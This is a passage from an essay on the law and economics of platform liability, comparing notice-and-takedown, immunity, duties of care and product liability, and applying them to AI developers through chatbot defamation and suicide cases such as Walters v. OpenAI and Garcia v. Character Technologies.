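Under liability on notice, the victim can do the checking. Suppose it costs her $5 to find out whether a post about her is harmful. With $100 at stake, she will check only if the risk is above 5%, and will otherwise accept the risk. The platform removes whatever she reports, since giving up $1 is better than paying $100, so it never pays compensation.

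People can complain about an item without checking whether it is harmful. If complaints are free and everyone does this, the platform receives a notice about every item and can't use the notices to tell which items are harmful. Because it has been notified, it is liable for every harmful item it leaves up, so it removes too much, as it would under strict liability.

The penalty for false copyright notices under section 512 could discourage careless complaints, but courts have weakened it by protecting senders who sincerely believe that a use is infringing, even if the belief is unreasonable. Grimmelmann and Zhang prefer the "trusted flagger" system in the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities can designate organizations that must report accurately and whose notices platforms must handle first.

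The extreme result depends on complaints being free, and Grimmelmann and Zhang suggest improving their model by adding the cost of notices. The result also conflicts with the earlier criticism that takedown rules give firms too little reason to prevent harm. Both criticisms can be right about different harms. A platform may remove too much when it receives masses of careless copyright notices, and may do too little about harms whose victims never learn what happened to them.

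### Evidence of over-removal

Most of the evidence comes from copyright, and Grimmelmann and Zhang think it shows a general bias toward removing too much. In a 2005 study they cite, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined notices sent under section 512 and found that about a third made a questionable claim of infringement. Businesses sent most of the notices, often against competitors, and very few users replied with a counter-notice. Daniel Seng later collected a larger set and questioned the validity of many of the notices, especially those from automated systems.

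Users may also become more cautious about what they post. Jonathon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would react to receiving a takedown notice. Seventy-two percent said they would be less likely to share material they had created themselves, and only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong. The situations were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when they have something to lose.

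The lost speech can be important. Grimmelmann and Zhang note that the most scandalous accusations against public figures are more likely to be false, but also more important to publish if true. The Prodigy user's accusations of fraud against the brokerage Stratton Oakmont are an example. Its founder, Jordan Belfort, later went to prison for securities fraud, and a service that deleted every post accusing a brokerage of fraud would have deleted some useful warnings.

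This research is good evidence that a takedown rule encourages people to send bad notices, and that users rarely correct the mistakes. A questionable notice doesn't always lead to a wrongful removal, though, because the site may refuse it or the claim may turn out to be valid. The studies also don't measure whether platforms with immunity spend more on prevention, which is what defenders of immunity would need to show.

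### Protecting the search without protecting the harm

The model's prediction about prevention is awkward for defenders of immunity. In the model, an immune platform never pays to find out whether an item is harmful, because the answer wouldn't change its liability. Section 230 removed the penalty Prodigy faced for reviewing users' posts, but it gave services no new incentive to do so.

Grimmelmann and Zhang stress that almost all platforms want to do some moderation for commercial reasons, because the worst material drives users away. This supports immunity where harmful material is bad for business but not, as Spier and Van Loo object, where harm is profitable.

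Lawmakers can also protect a firm that looks for harmful content without giving it immunity for what it finds. The EU's earlier rules for hosting services had no such "Good Samaritan" protection. Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, whom Grimmelmann and Zhang cite, argued that this gave platforms a reason not to monitor. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act later added the protection.

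The protection is narrower than the American one, because a European host must remove any illegal post it finds if it wants to stay exempt, while a US service can leave a defamatory post up and keep its immunity. Searching can therefore still expose the European host to some legal risk, but much less than it could have exposed Prodigy to, which faced liability for messages that nobody at the company had read.

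The moderator's dilemma is therefore a good argument for Good Samaritan protection, which a legislature could combine with a takedown rule or even a negligence rule. Defenders of blanket immunity also need to argue that liability would make firms remove too much content, and the strength of that argument depends heavily on how much of its content's value a firm captures.

### How well the model fits an AI developer

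Grimmelmann and Zhang think blanket immunity is easiest to justify when p is far below s, harmful and harmless items are hard to tell apart, and the harmful ones are unprofitable. They believe many kinds of online content meet these conditions. Whether section 230 covers AI output at all is disputed, but the same conditions can help in deciding whether an AI developer should have similar protection.

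Hosts capture little of a post's value for two reasons. Information spreads beyond the site, as when viewers remember a plumbing tutorial or repost a dance video elsewhere. The person who posts something also usually gains much more from it than the host does. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, mostly benefits the customer who asked, and many customers pay. This makes the developer more like a manufacturer, which can capture much of a product's value in its price.

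If an answer is worth $10 to society and $8 to the developer, a strictly liable developer will refuse to give it once the risk of a $100 harm passes 8%. The ideal cutoff is 10%, so the developer refuses only slightly too often. If the answer is worth only $1 to the developer, the developer will refuse once the risk passes 1%.

The gap won't be small for every AI product. A free chatbot may earn almost nothing by explaining a medical test result to someone who badly needs to understand it. Even when users pay a flat monthly fee, answering one more question brings in no extra money, and refusing a risky one creates only a small chance of losing the customer. Strict liability would probably make such a chatbot refuse many harmless questions, the AI equivalent of over-removal. The case for protection is therefore stronger for free, general-purpose chatbots than for expensive business tools, whose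 prices can more easily reflect the risk.

Like the host, AI developers have imperfect information. A question about poisons might come from a novelist or a murderer. Classifiers can estimate the risk with little effort, but they don't provide certainty, as a check does in the theoretical model. Checking whether a chatbot's accusation against a real person is true may take hours of research.

The model's worst fit for AI developers is its assumption that the platform can't change λ, the probability of harm. An AI developer can lower λ through safety training.

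Suppose a type of answer earns the developer $1 and has a 5% chance of doing $100 of harm. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $4 on each answer, so it would refuse to give them. If safety training cut the risk to 0.5%, the developer would make 50 cents per answer after damages, and would pay up to that much per answer for the training. An immune developer would make $1 per answer with or without the training, so it would pay nothing for it unless its customers noticed the difference.

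## The case for setting duties of care in advance

Some scholars propose an alternative to both takedown and immunity that would shield a firm from liability only if it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, whether or not anyone has complained. A regulator could enforce that standard through inspections before anyone is hurt, or a court could apply it when a victim sues. Either way, the firm would have a reason to invest in safeguards that it could skip under a takedown rule.

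### When regulation works better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between the two systems: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Firms usually know more than regulators about how to prevent the harm they cause, which is a reason to prefer liability to duties set in advance. A firm that must pay for harm will use what it knows to find the cheapest precautions, while a regulator may order the wrong ones. A video site, for example, knows much better than a government agency which of its filters work. An AI developer also knows its own training data and users best, but its advantage is smaller because developers don't fully understand what a new model can do, and a government may know more about some dangers,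 such as which biological information would help someone build a weapon.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. Most harms on a large platform, such as the sale of a counterfeit handbag, are tiny compared with its assets, though one bad case could bankrupt a small site. An AI system that helped someone start an epidemic could do more damage than any developer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, so even under strict liability it wouldn't pay more than that to remove the risk.

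The case for regulation is also stronger when a developer might escape a lawsuit. A person defamed on a public page can usually find the page and identify the host, but a fraud victim may not know that a chatbot was involved. A regulator can inspect the developer's misuse monitoring without waiting for the victim to find out.

Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims to have been hurt, while a regulator has to check careful firms as well as careless ones. Inspecting every website with a comment section would be extremely expensive. Inspecting the few companies that train the most capable AI models would cost much less, although many more firms build products on those models.

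The case for regulation is stronger for a leading AI developer than for an ordinary host, mainly because the worst harms are larger and harder to trace. Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows this pattern, using liability to control everyday accidents and regulation to directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment.

The two systems can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little and liability is too easy to escape. Suppose a basic safeguard costs each of two firms $4 million and prevents $10 million of harm at each. An advanced safeguard costs $20 million and prevents a further $80 million of harm at Firm A, but only $10 million at Firm B. The regulator can't tell the firms apart, and victims recover 30% of their losses.

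| Rule | What the firms buy | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | A buys the advanced safeguard | $60 million |
| Regulator requires both safeguards, with no liability | Both firms buy both | $62 million |
| Regulator requires the basic safeguard, and firms are strictly liable | Both buy the basic one, and A adds the advanced one | $72 million |

Under liability alone, neither firm buys the basic safeguard, because it would save each of them only $3 million in damages. Regulation alone makes Firm B waste money on the advanced safeguard. When the two are combined, both firms buy the basic safeguard and Firm B doesn't waste money on the advanced one.

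### Protection for reasonable care

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, argue for a negligence-based system in Europe. They want the rule to minimize the combined cost of harm and of finding and removing illegal material, rather than to eliminate that material altogether. Platforms already do some of this voluntarily. Amazon, for example, works with brands to put a unique barcode on each product so that it can detect counterfeits. But platforms don't bear all the harm that illegal material causes, so they may do too little.

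Buiten and colleagues would expect more from a platform the more it is involved in what its users do. They question whether Amazon should be able to call itself a mere platform for sellers when it stores a counterfeit, ships it and processes the payment. European law at the time made greater involvement risky, because the EU's Court of Justice limited the hosting exemption to passive, neutral services. They therefore wanted a Good Samaritan clause alongside the negligence standard.

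They are cautious about how much policing to demand, because private companies could censor lawful speech and heavy monitoring requirements could fall hardest on small entrants. They also want users and victims to share the work, since a victim may spot the harm more easily even though only the platform can remove it. Complaints would therefore remain useful under a duty of care.

*Who Moderates the Moderators?*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research organization, sets out a more detailed plan for changing section 230. A service would keep its immunity for users' illegal conduct only if it took reasonable care to prevent that conduct. If it did, it wouldn't be liable just because it failed to stop something harmful. What counts as reasonable would depend on the service's size, its users and the cost of compliance.

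Defamation and similar claims about speech would follow a different rule, much closer to notice-and-takedown. A service would be liable only if it failed to remove a post that it knew or should have known was defamatory. Kenneth Zeran, who called AOL on the first day of the T-shirt hoax, would probably have had a claim under this rule. A service wouldn't be presumed to know that a post was defamatory just because it moderated content, so deleting one post wouldn't automatically make it liable for missing a copy elsewhere.

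ICLE also worries that an open-ended duty would bring more lawsuits than most services could survive. It therefore proposes that a government agency convene a body of interested parties to certify moderation standards. A service that was sued could answer by showing that it followed a certified standard. The judge would then dismiss the case early unless the victim had specific evidence that the service hadn't followed it.

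Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give an economic reason for setting duties of care in advance. When courts make mistakes, careful firms can't predict whether they will lose in court, and some will abandon activities that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. For example, unpredictable lawsuits might drive a free chatbot that explains medical test results off the market. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk.

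### A minimum level of screening

A duty of care could still make a product more expensive for the people who depend on it. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) models an online marketplace that is liable for products that infringe intellectual property rights unless it meets a minimum level of screening. Brand owners decide whether to develop new products, imitators copy them, and the marketplace takes a percentage of what both earn.

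Under their assumptions, a brand owner with a new product expects to earn, per buyer,

(1 − τ)[πb + (1 − ν)φ(πm − πb)]

after paying the marketplace's commission, τ. Here πm is its profit before commission if it has no imitator, and πb is the smaller profit it makes if it has one. A share ν of imitators are legal, and the marketplace catches each of the others with probability φ.

Suppose a brand owner makes $10 alone, or $6 alongside an imitator that makes $5. The marketplace earns a commission on $11 if the imitator stays and on $10 if it is removed, so once the original product exists, the marketplace has a reason to leave the copy up. This can hurt the marketplace in the long run, because brand owners develop fewer products when they expect more copying. But the marketplace may still choose to screen very little.

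If half of imitators are legal and the commission is 20%, raising the chance of catching an illegal one from 20% to 80% increases the brand owner's expected profit from $5.12 to $6.08. More brand owners would then find it worthwhile to innovate. But if the marketplace also raised its commission above about 33%, the brand owner would earn less than before. Jeon and colleagues find that having to screen can lead a marketplace to raise its commission, and that liability makes society worse off if innovation falls as a result. If the commission falls, innovation rises, although the lower commission may also attract more imitators.

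The model shows that these side effects are possible, but not how often they happen. It also assumes that brand owners can't have copies removed and that copies don't harm the people who buy them, so it can't be used to judge whether minimum screening is better than notice-and-takedown. For AI, the closest parallel is a developer that charges other businesses to build on its AI system. If a safety standard led the developer to raise prices, some useful products might never appear, but that loss would have to be weighed against any injuries the standard prevented, which the model doesn't include.

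### Lower penalties for firms that look

A firm that searches for wrongdoing may find evidence against itself. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) show in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that, for this reason, holding a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes can backfire. They distinguish prevention, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, from policing, which means monitoring, investigating and reporting. Policing discourages wrongdoing but also makes the firm more likely to pay for any that remains.

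In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines as well as the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore won't monitor, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

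Excusing any firm that monitors properly would solve this problem, but the firm would then pay nothing for the three remaining violations. It would have too little reason to take other precautions or to cut back a dangerous line of business. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high default penalty, with a reduced penalty for firms that monitor, investigate and report what they find. The default and reduced penalties each equal the harm divided by the chance of detection.

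If each violation does $1 million of harm, the default penalty is $5 million and the reduced one is $2 million. The firm expects to pay one default penalty ($5 million) without monitoring and one and a half reduced penalties ($3 million) with it. The $2 million it saves equals the harm from the two violations that monitoring prevents, so the firm will monitor whenever monitoring costs less than the harm it prevents.

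Reporting may need a stronger incentive. Once the firm has discovered a violation, it can report it and pay $2 million, or keep quiet and risk paying $5 million. It will keep quiet if the government has less than a 40% chance of finding out. If that chance were only 20%, the default penalty would have to be more than $10 million to make the firm report. The penalty for silence might have to be very large for an AI developer, because outsiders would rarely discover misuse in private conversations.

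Arlen and Kraakman favor duties for policing and strict liability for most prevention, because the firm usually knows better than a court which preventive measures work. Misuse monitoring is a form of policing, so their argument supports requiring AI developers to do it and reducing the penalty for those that do it well. Data filtering is closer to prevention, which they would leave to the firm's judgment while making the firm pay for the harm that remains. Red-teaming is partly prevention and partly policing, because it can make a model safer but also produces records that a victim's lawyer could use.

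The comparison with employees isn't perfect, because monitoring doesn't deter a model. Fraudsters may avoid a chatbot if they know the developer is watching, but monitoring reduces the accusations a model invents only if the developer uses what it learns to fix the model.

### Writing the standard and keeping it current

All these proposals depend on somebody choosing the right standard. Firms will monitor too little if courts set a monitoring duty too low, and too much if they set it too high. Arlen and Kraakman still think a poorly designed duty is generally better than strict liability for getting firms to monitor, since strict liability may produce no monitoring at all. They expect courts to judge equipment such as cameras more easily than human effort, and to struggle most where an industry has no standard method. A regulator can check whether an AI developer has installed an output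 classifier, but will find it much harder to tell whether the red team tried hard enough.

The people best able to write an AI standard often work for the companies that would have to follow it. Those companies would benefit from an easy standard, or from one so expensive that new competitors couldn't meet it. ICLE's plan to bring several groups together might reduce this problem, but the other groups would still depend on developers for much of their information.

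Standards can also go out of date. When the EU adopted its original hosting exemption in 2000, checking everything users stored would have been extremely costly. Buiten and colleagues note that by 2019 machine learning had made illegal material cheaper to detect. A standard based on what was reasonable in 2000 would by then have required too little.

A firm that avoids all liability by complying with an outdated standard has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a new safeguard costs $8 million and would prevent $30 million of harm, but the standard doesn't require it. The firm won't buy the safeguard unless its customers care. If the firm still had to compensate the 30% of victims who successfully sued, the safeguard would save it $9 million, so the firm would buy it. This is a good reason to reduce penalties for firms that comply instead of eliminating them. Schwartzstein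 and Shleifer think complete protection is right for some activities and a reduced penalty is right for others.

Compliance may also turn into paperwork, because a firm that earns protection by proving it was careful has an incentive to spend money on the proof. ICLE's plan is vulnerable to this because a victim would need specific evidence that a service broke the certified standard before she could demand its internal records through the court, and most of that evidence would be in those records.

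Arlen and Kraakman are more optimistic that courts can recognize a sham. For example, a court can compare a brokerage's recordings with its telephone records to see whether it taped its brokers' calls. But they also argue that the US sentencing guidelines, which since 1991 have reduced fines for convicted companies with compliance programs, give firms poor incentives to monitor and report. If a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, they suggest inspecting its monitoring and penalizing failures before any wrongdoing comes to light. For an AI developer whose model could do $1 trillion of damage, a penalty after the disaster would come too late to help much.

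## The case that AI developers are makers, not hosts

Platform law generally assumes that someone other than the platform created the harmful material. An AI model composes its own output, so some lawyers and judges see its developer as a maker, closer to a car company than to a website. If they are right, the safe harbors that legislatures wrote for hosts don't fit AI developers, and "takedown" may not describe anything a developer can do.

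### Whose words a chatbot produces

In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for a false statement in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. One summary had described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German law has long treated search engines as only indirectly liable for what they display. Such a search engine generally has to act only after it learns of a clear violation, much as it would under notice-and-takedown.

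According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the summaries use new wording, that they contain claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them like search results would leave victims without a remedy. The last reason has no real parallel on a hosting site. A woman who finds a fake image of herself there can at least try to sue the person who uploaded it, but when a model generates a false accusation, there is no author other than the developer to sue.

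The remedy still looked a lot like a takedown. The court ordered Google not to repeat the false claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The ruling isn't final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management (2026).

In the United States, section 230 protects a service only for information that somebody else provided, so the question is whether it covers generated text. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that Justice Gorsuch and two of the law's drafters have suggested it doesn't. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry" and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or analyzing other people's content.

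Courts have mostly not had to decide whether AI developers are makers or hosts. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that no court had explicitly extended section 230 immunity to AI output. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, didn't raise section 230 when a mother sued it over her son's death, according to Fortune (2025). In *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal court in California considered ads that advertisers had made with Meta's AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) think that platforms could lose their immunity for such ads if other courts follow the March 2026 decision and treat the output as the platform's own creation. But the court was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

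Opponents argue that a model's output derives from other people's writing. Henderson and colleagues attribute this view to the lawyer Jess Miers, who thinks section 230 should protect ChatGPT. Courts have protected Google's automatic search snippets because the text came from the summarized pages. The argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a news story, but it is hard to apply when a chatbot makes an accusation that appears in no source.

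### How safety work can weaken immunity

Henderson and colleagues think the answer under section 230 may depend on how a system produces its text.

| Design | How it answers | Likely position under section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes only | Copies passages from existing pages word for word | Probably immune, like search snippets |
| Retrieval | Looks up pages, then paraphrases and combines them | Uncertain, and weaker if the answer adds claims of its own |
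| Basic text model | Predicts new text from patterns in its training data | Usually not immune |
| Model trained on company feedback | Learns from material the company commissions to improve its answers | Weaker, because the company helps shape the content |

The design with the best legal protection isn't necessarily the safest. One system that only quotes sources was asked what to do during a seizure, and it returned the part of a medical page that listed what not to do. A court might deny immunity there, because the system changed the page's meaning. But a system that accurately repeated somebody's encouragement to commit suicide might keep its immunity, while a developer that trained its model to avoid such material might lose it.

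Prodigy faced the same problem when it screened its users' messages in the 1990s. In *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Henderson warns that current law might encourage "a more hands-off approach to safety". Copyright law complicates the choice further, because a developer whose model relies heavily on particular sources has a stronger claim to section 230 immunity but a weaker claim that its copying is fair use.

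The warning looks less serious in 2026 than it did in 2023. A developer has no reason to weaken its safety training to preserve an immunity that courts are unlikely to grant, and customers dislike chatbots that repeat horrific material. The danger would return if a higher court extended section 230 to systems that stay close to their sources. Henderson and colleagues suggest reading the law's Good Samaritan protection broadly enough that a good-faith effort to remove false statements can't increase a developer's liability. They concede that courts may not apply it to a model whose messages the company has written by hand.

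Losing immunity doesn't by itself make a developer liable, because the victim still has to prove a claim. In the 1990s, a court ruled that the publisher of a manual for contract killers could be liable after a reader murdered three people. Henderson and colleagues consider the ruling narrow, because the publisher had made unusual admissions that helped prove it intended to assist criminals. A developer whose chatbot gave a murderer the same instructions would almost never have intended that. Knowing in general that a model sometimes helps criminals would probably not be enough to make its developer liable for aiding and abetting.

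Rules that depend on a developer's state of mind can also reward it for not checking what its model produces. A negligence rule avoids part of that problem, but Henderson and colleagues worry that developers would respond by adding warnings not to trust the output, without improving the output much. Liability for every falsehood could be just as unhelpful, because the easiest way to comply is to build a chatbot that only says nice things about people. Henderson and colleagues would instead give a safe harbor to developers that used standard practices to reduce the risk of false statements.

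### Chatbots as products

Product liability avoids the question of intent, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it meant no harm. The leading American case on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

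Character.AI argued that product liability couldn't apply because its app was a service. Judge Conway separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Courts generally don't treat words or images as products, but Garcia, the plaintiff, had also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to report problems. Conway accepted that the app was a product for claims arising from design defects like these. She also found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, which was enough at that stage to give them a duty to take precautions.

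Under section 512, handling complaints helps a host qualify for protection from liability for what its users upload. In Garcia's suit, by contrast, a reporting tool was only one of several safety features that the company had allegedly failed to build, and having one wouldn't have excused the lack of age checks.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider trend in which courts examine how software functions instead of asking whether software in general can be a product. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts have been willing to consider claims about the design of AI systems without discussing section 230.

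But Conway ruled before any trial, when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* stresses that much remains in dispute, including whether a chatbot is a product and how to prove that it caused a suicide. The largest uncertainty is whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If it does, most injury claims would probably fail. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech.

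The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they generally have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply safety updates while the software remains under its control, so developers have a reason to fix problems after release as well as before.

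The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not damage to reputation alone. Conway likewise excluded ideas and expressions from the product claims. Product liability therefore fits a chatbot that contributes to a suicide better than one that calls an innocent person a fraudster.

### What a developer can do after a complaint

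In 2023, a version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Mark Lemley, one of Henderson's co-authors, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The researchers suspect that the model connected him with the subject because he writes about it. If so, the accusation may never have existed in any document. A website could respond to Lemley's complaint by deleting a page, but an AI developer has no stored copy of the accusation to delete, only a model that is likely to produce it.

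The quickest option is to block the prompt or the output. The developer can refuse questions about Lemley and trade secrets, or check each answer for the offending sentence before the user sees it. Neither changes the model. But a filter that looks for "misappropriated trade secrets" will miss "stole confidential designs", and a list of forbidden questions will miss the same question in French.

A classifier handles rewording much better because it evaluates an answer's meaning. It can detect an accusation of theft in many forms, though determined users may still find ways around it. It also blocks some harmless answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day about named people, and 1,000 contain a false accusation. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 900 falsehoods and about 10,000 harmless answers. A filter that checks only answers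 about Lemley would block far fewer answers, but it would not stop false accusations against anyone else.

Falsehoods are harder to filter than dangerous instructions. A classifier can recognize a recipe for nerve gas from its content. It can also recognize that an answer accuses Richard Nixon of a cover-up, but it needs a reliable source to determine that this accusation is true and the one about Lemley is false.

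The developer could instead retrain the model on examples of accurate answers, or of declining to answer when it lacks evidence. This can improve its responses to questions that weren't in the examples, so one complaint may lead to a fix that protects many people. But the improvement is hard to predict, and training can make the model worse in other ways. Henderson and colleagues note that human feedback made models more helpful and less harmful overall, but worse at estimating their own accuracy. The developer would also have to test the next model, because the old fault may return.

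Another possibility is unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. A common method adjusts the model until it performs badly on the unwanted material but still performs well on everything else. This makes sense for a copied song lyric or the steps for making a toxin, but less so for the accusation against Lemley, which may never have been in the model's training data.

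Unlearning also tends to hide knowledge more than erase it. A model that seems to have lost knowledge of a subject may still answer a reworded question about it, and brief further training can often restore much of the knowledge. Filtering dangerous documents out of the next model's training data is more durable, because that model never trains on them. Even then, it may infer some of the missing material from related knowledge or read it in a document that a user supplies.

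Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. That stops every version of the harmful output on its own service, but it also takes the model away from everyone else. Few people would want a company to switch off a chatbot with millions of users because of one false sentence about a law professor. But withdrawal might be reasonable if a model reliably helped people make weapons.

None of these measures affects open weights that somebody has already downloaded. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's output, and a person with a copy can run the model on a private computer. The developer's filters usually run on its own servers, so they don't apply to that copy. Retraining or unlearning produces a new set of weights, which the person doesn't have to use. Removing the model from a download site prevents some new downloads but doesn't delete existing copies.

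The maker and the host are also most clearly separate when a model's weights are open. Henderson and colleagues think that a site offering chats with another company's model would probably have section 230 immunity, while the company that made the model might not. The host can respond to a complaint by removing the model from its site, but the maker has to rely almost entirely on what it did before release.

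### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh thinks complaints can still be useful in defamation law. Public figures who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. An AI company is very unlikely to know in advance that its model will defame a particular person, but Volokh argues that the company may meet the test if someone reports a specific falsehood and it refuses to act.

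*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how liability after notice would work. A man called R.R. tells a company that its chatbot has invented a federal prosecution of him, with quotations attributed to real publications. An employee searches the publications and finds that the quotations don't exist. The company adds the allegation to a table, and software checks new answers against the table before users see them. If the company doesn't do this fairly promptly, it is knowingly or recklessly repeating a falsehood.

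The filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless mentions of R.R. Volokh accepts this because the company would have to take only reasonable steps. He also thinks evasion matters less here than for dangerous instructions, because most people who look up R.R. want the truth and won't try to trick the filter. Anyone who does try will probably know not to trust the answer.

Volokh is also inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate who is right if a credible source made the allegation and R.R. simply denies it. When Kenneth Zeran sued AOL, Chief Judge Wilkinson pointed out that people could use takedown rules to get true criticism removed, and Volokh's limit would make that harder. The company would still have to check whether a quotation exists, much as a newspaper reporter can't ignore evidence that a story is false.

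Notice-and-blocking requires more than section 512, because the company must try to keep the falsehood from coming back. But under this theory the company would still owe R.R. nothing for the answers it gave before he complained. Volokh doesn't intend notice-and-blocking to be the only basis for liability. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he also considers negligence claims and compares them to product liability for defective designs. Such claims could give a company reason to reduce false accusations in general.

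Henderson and colleagues are more doubtful about takedown, because a chatbot usually writes each answer anew. They would still include it among a developer's best practices for persistent errors, with protection against false complaints meant to hide the truth. The disagreement is fairly small, since Volokh's filter doesn't delete anything and, under both proposals, a complaint is a reason to change what the system does next.

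### What *Walters v. OpenAI* decided

A Georgia court ruled on a chatbot's false accusation in May 2025, but the case was too weak to test Volokh's idea. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT wrongly indicated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

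Walters lost for three independent reasons. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up and had seen warnings about it. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He also conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't asked for a retraction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would produce errors. The court replied that finding negligence on that basis would amount to strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he didn't challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had made great efforts to reduce errors.

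The ruling gives developers some reason to invest in accuracy, since OpenAI's efforts to do so helped it defeat the claim. But its disclaimers also helped, and they cost almost nothing. Goldman thinks lawsuits of this kind are finished if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

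Because Walters never asked for a retraction, the court didn't have to decide what a company owes someone who complains and gets no response. Later plaintiffs may have better cases. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over output that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The judge thought the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later.

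### Harm that a complaint can't correct

Blocking after notice works best when harm builds up over time. If a false accusation would hurt someone at a steady rate for a year and the developer blocks it on day 30, the block prevents about 92% of the harm. The real share might be much lower, because an employer who reads the accusation on day three may reject the person for a job. A correction can still help restore the person's reputation, and a court can award money for the lost job.

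After a complaint, a developer can stop its model from making more fake intimate images of a woman, but it can't recall the ones that users have saved or posted elsewhere. A complaint about a suicide or a mass shooting comes too late to prevent any harm to the people who died.

A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that plaintiffs in the litigation argue section 230 doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a product that communicates with its users, not a passive store of other people's information.

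Under a pure takedown rule, OpenAI could defeat such a claim by showing that nobody had complained before the shooting. Under negligence or product liability, a court would have to examine the safeguards OpenAI had in place before the shooting. OpenAI might still win, since the plaintiffs would have to prove that better safeguards would have made a difference.

People other than victims can also complain, however. If a researcher reports that a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin, the developer can add a classifier before anyone uses the instructions. A rule that treated such reports as notice would prevent some harms that a rule limited to victims' complaints would not. It would still depend on someone finding the fault before an attacker did, and if a model's weights were open, even an early warning could come after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

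## What platforms built when the law asked only for takedown

Websites that host users' material have worked under a takedown rule for copyright since 1998. Their record is the closest test we have of whether AI developers would invest in prevention under a similar rule. Most hosts built little more than systems for handling complaints, as critics of the rule would predict. A few of the largest also built expensive filters that section 512 doesn't require, and people disagree about why.

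### Twenty complaint desks and nine machines

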